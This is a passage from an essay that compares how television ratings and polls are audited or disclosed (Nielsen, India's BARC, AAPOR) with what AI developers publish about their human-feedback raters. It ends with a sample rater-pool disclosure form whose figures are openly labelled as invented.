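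Senator Conrad Burns, a former broadcaster, proposed a law that would have forced Nielsen to accept the council's audits and make changes if its ratings fell below minimum standards. Nielsen was, as Burns put it, "the only game in town", so customers who distrusted its ratings had no alternative. Ivie didn't ask for the law and warned that it raised complex antitrust and liability questions. He wanted audits before launch, but not a blanket ban on selling unaccredited ratings. Such a ban could keep a better method off the market while auditors examined it. Congress didn't pass the bill.

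The council relies mainly on the threat of withdrawing its approval, and the evidence on how well this works is mixed. When the council suspended Nielsen's accreditation in 2021, no major television customer took significant business elsewhere. But after it threatened to withdraw approval in September 2025, Nielsen worked on all four of the council's demands. Nielsen may have wanted some of these improvements anyway, and pressure from customers makes it hard to isolate the council's influence.

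Those customers are also the judges. Nielsen told Advanced Television (*Nielsen delays The Gauge after methodology adjustment*, 2026) that the council's television committee has more than 80 Nielsen clients, and that they "overwhelmingly drove" the quick move to the new population figures. Customers understand the product and have good reasons to look for errors, but they also know which changes would make them money.

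The dispute over the August changes shows how hard it is to separate the two. Front Office Sports' *NFL Isn't Happy With Nielsen's Latest Methodology Changes* (2026) reports that the National Football League called the changes "overly rushed". The league has long argued that Nielsen misses many people who watch games in groups, and its head of data, Paul Ballew, described the new results as very negative for sports. Yet Front Office Sports' *Nielsen Set to Make Co-Viewing Official Just As Fall Sports Arrive* (2026) reports that in a trial at major events in February, counting group viewing with wrist-worn meters raised audience figures by an average of 4.19%. The trial covered only one of the seven changes, so the league could still lose from all seven together, or gain less than it thinks it should, but neither result would show whether the new figures are accurate.

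Trade groups can also make mistakes when they check a ratings company's work. In December 2025, the VAB published a study alleging "deep instability" in the combined ratings, based partly on 30 football games. According to Front Office Sports' *Nielsen Ratings, Including Sports, Under Fire* (2025), Nielsen replied that the VAB had left out viewing that took place later the same day or outside the home, and had mishandled games shown in different time zones. An auditor with access to Nielsen's records can settle such a dispute more reliably than public statements from the two sides.

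In a fair procedure, the auditors would judge each method before anyone knows whose ratings will rise. But comparing old and new results is also a good way to find mistakes. The council could do both by recording its opinion of a method first and then asking customers to look for results that make no sense.

### India's power to stop the ratings

India's government took on a kind of power that the American council lacks. Its 2026 ratings policy requires agencies to register with it and follow rules on panel size, audits, governance and methods. exchange4media's *BARC blackout* (2026) reports that in July the ministry of information and broadcasting told BARC, the industry's ratings body, to stop publishing television ratings. The ministry was considering BARC's registration at the time.

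The industry still owns BARC, with broadcasters holding 60% and advertisers and advertising agencies 20% each, but ownership no longer gives them the right to publish the panel's results. On July 24 the Kerala High Court lifted a temporary block on the rule that excludes landing-page viewing, but on August 31 exchange4media was still reporting a blackout.

The ministry's power gives ratings agencies a much stronger reason to comply than the threat of losing a seal of approval does. Using it also left advertisers and channels without their usual ratings for weeks. They could use older ratings and other data for a while, but a small channel whose audience had grown since June would have had trouble proving it.

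The policy also gives the government a say in what counts as viewing. Excluding landing pages is easy to defend, since people don't choose to watch them, and BARC supported the rule. Other decisions could be harder to separate from politics, because the ratings cover news channels that report on the government. The policy cuts the minimum net worth for a ratings agency from 200 million rupees to 50 million, which may eventually reduce the damage from a halt by making it easier for competitors to enter. But if several agencies publish different figures, buyers and sellers will have to agree on which to use.

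A regulator of AI rater pools would also have to choose between requiring disclosure and letting customers decide, or forbidding developers from using ratings that fail an audit. A ban is easier to justify for a model that gives medical advice than for one that writes poems.

### The Transparency Initiative for polls

Pollsters have a lighter system. In 2014 AAPOR, their professional body, started its Transparency Initiative. Members promise to publish certain facts about each survey, including who paid for it, the exact questions, the population it describes, how the pollster found respondents, the dates, the sample size and the weighting. AAPOR periodically checks whether members keep the promise.

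It doesn't judge whether its members' methods are good. A pollster can use an opt-in sample and remain a member as long as it says so. This disclosure lets other people judge the methods or repeat the work. Pew Research Center could test the alarming result on young Americans and the Holocaust because it knew the exact wording of the original question.

The polling analysis site FiveThirtyEight found that pollsters that belonged to the initiative or shared data with the Roper Center archive had smaller average errors in elections than other pollsters did. But participation is voluntary, so this may be because more accurate pollsters are more likely to take part.

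Suppose half of all pollsters are careful, with an average error of 4 points, and half are careless, with an average error of 6. Joining has no effect on accuracy, but 80% of the careful pollsters join and only 20% of the careless ones do. Members then have an average error of 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 6 = 4.4 points, compared with 5.6 for nonmembers. Membership would help a reader choose between two unfamiliar pollsters, even though making everyone join wouldn't make any poll more accurate.

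A better test would compare the same pollsters' errors before and after they joined, using nonmembers' errors in the same elections as a baseline. Even that test could mislead if pollsters tend to join when they are already improving their methods. The evidence also may not carry over to AI ratings, which, unlike election polls, can't eventually be checked against an official result.

### What AI developers disclose about raters

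*Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) reviews what AI developers publish about how they collect human feedback. Chalkidis read the papers, technical reports and similar documents for six families of models (OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen), covering versions released between 2022 and August 2025, and looked for answers to ten questions. Several of the questions are about the raters, including how the developer hired and trained them, how many there were and whether it considered their demographics.

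Developers mostly explained what raters had to do, such as choosing between two answers, and how they used the results in training. They said little about how they selected and trained raters, how raters' backgrounds might affect the data, or how they chose prompts and filtered the ratings. Chalkidis found recent documents less open and criticized developers for not disclosing how they collected human feedback.

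OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT paper is still a standard for comparison. OpenAI published enough about its raters, including how few of them answered its survey, for readers to see how little the demographic figures show. Chalkidis relied partly on this paper and others from about the same time to decide what to ask about newer models.

Some companies disclosed too little for Chalkidis to include them. In the documentation for one model, the French company Mistral wrote a single sentence about its feedback data, saying it had trained the model on "a paired feedback dataset". Researchers have since published fuller accounts of projects such as Community Alignment, but those accounts describe public datasets, so a customer can't learn from them who rated the answers for a particular commercial model.

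Chalkidis's review has the same limitation as the 1961 report to Congress. A reader of documents can find out what a developer says it did, but not whether it did it. It is also hard to know why a developer publishes nothing about its raters. It may want to hide a careful process from competitors, or it may never have collected the information.

### The case for secrecy

Developers have legitimate reasons to keep some information private. Good ratings are expensive, and a competitor could copy detailed instructions or hire away a vendor's best specialists. If a developer published its known-answer items, raters could memorize them. A list of raters would also help anyone who wanted to bribe them, which is why Nielsen tells its panel members to keep their membership secret.

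Raters have their own interest in privacy. Suppose a developer has 12 raters in one language and publishes a table of their age, sex, education and region. Colleagues could probably recognize several of them. If the developer also released individual ratings, even without names, those colleagues could learn what a rater thinks about religion or abortion.

These reasons justify withholding only particular details. A developer can report that it used 600 raters and that the busiest tenth did 30% of the work without revealing any prompts or names. It can combine small groups in published tables. An outside auditor could see the rest under a confidentiality agreement, compare the vendors' payment records with the reported number of raters and publish only the findings. Nielsen also has competitors and keeps its panel secret, yet it discloses its methods to customers.

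It is harder to find someone with the power to insist on disclosure and audits. Television networks and advertisers buy ratings directly and can lose money if the ratings are too high or too low. Businesses that buy access to an AI model rarely see the ratings used to train it and may not know that a rater pool exists. Large customers could require disclosure in their contracts and choose the auditor together, while the developer pays the auditor's direct costs. This would copy the useful part of the American council's arrangement, though customers might still care more about cheap, popular models than about whether the raters represented the public.

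Published figures can also become targets. If customers judge pools by the number of raters, a developer could hire hundreds of people to do one task each while a few regulars still do most of the work. A useful disclosure form therefore has to cover the number of raters, how the work was divided among them, and the people who refused, failed or left as well as those who remained.

### A disclosure form for an invented rater pool

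Every figure in this form is invented. It leaves out prompts, known-answer items and any demographic group with fewer than 20 raters.

| Item | Disclosure |
|---|---|
| Project and dates | Comparisons of everyday advice, used to train a reward model, January to June 2026. Different raters evaluated the finished model. |
| Target population | US adults who use a chatbot at least once a month. |
| Recruitment | Opt-in. Two vendors offered work to 4,000 people on their lists. Nobody knows how many people saw the advertisements that built those lists. |
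| Offers and outcomes | 3,000 ignored or refused the offer, 200 failed the screening test, 160 passed but did no work, and 640 rated answers. |
| Screening | 20 comparisons that the written rules clearly settle. The pass mark was 16. |
| Pay | $24 an hour, including training. |
| Raters removed | 40: 23 failed known-answer items, 11 worked from outside the United States and 6 submitted AI-written explanations. Removing them lowered the share of choices for the longer answer from 59% to 57%. |
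| Work completed | 600 remaining raters supplied 60,000 ratings, three for each of 20,000 pairs. The limit was 400 ratings per person. |
| Concentration | The busiest 60 raters supplied 30% of the ratings. The effective number of raters was 380 before weighting. |
| Who the raters were | By their own account, 54% were under 35 (target population: 41%), 68% had a degree (target: 50%) and 5% mainly spoke Spanish at home (target: 9%). |
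| Weighting | Raked on age, sex, education, language and frequency of chatbot use, with targets from a 2025 probability survey. The effective number of raters fell to 290. |
| Precision | As evidence of a general taste for long answers, the ratings are worth about 5,000 independent ones, if the correlation between one rater's choices is 0.05. |
| Task design | Sides assigned at random, with options for "equally good", "equally bad" and "I can't judge". |
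| Consistency | All three raters gave the same verdict on 51% of pairs. When raters repeated 3,000 comparisons at least two weeks later, they changed 14% of their answers. |
| Changes during the project | One vendor replaced 40 raters in April. On a fixed set of answers, the share flagged as harmful fell from 30% in January to 27% in June. The developer made no adjustment. |
| Outside audit | Business customers chose an accounting firm, and the developer paid its direct costs. The firm checked payment and location records for all 640 raters and found the 11 who were working abroad. |
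| What the ratings can't show | Whether the advice is correct, or what chatbot users who would never do paid online work prefer. |
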